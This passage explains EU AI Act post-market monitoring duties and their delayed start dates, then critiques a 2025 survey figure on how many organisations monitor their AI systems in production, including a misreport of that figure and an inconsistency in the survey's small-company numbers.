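- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a monitoring plan.

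Like the FDA's change control plans, Article 43(4) allows changes that the company specified beforehand. The FDA reviews these plans, whereas providers of many high-risk systems in the EU carry out their own conformity assessment.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved their start to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives these dates. The fraud filter would probably be exempt, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

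### How many organisations monitor their systems

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, sponsored by the company Pacific AI, is the source of the widely quoted figure that 48% of organisations monitor their AI systems in production for accuracy, drift and misuse. The survey ran online from February 14 to May 29, 2025 and had 351 respondents. Most of the analysis covers the 316 whose organisations were at least considering generative AI.

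The figure is a weak estimate for organisations in general. Gradient Flow recruited respondents through its own and Pacific AI's newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. But only 30% of organisations had generative AI in production, and some of those that did not monitor may have had nothing to monitor. Among technical leaders, who are more likely to know, 55% reported monitoring.

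Dataversity misreports the figure, saying that 48% of organisations do not monitor their systems, when the survey found that 48% do. The survey also gives two figures for small companies, 9% in its key findings and 29% in its closing discussion, without explaining the difference.

An organisation may have a monitor but no plan for its alarms. In the same survey, 54% of organisations had a playbook for AI incidents, compared with 36% of small companies. The question was yes-or-no, so a "yes" could mean anything from a single page to a procedure that staff regularly practise.
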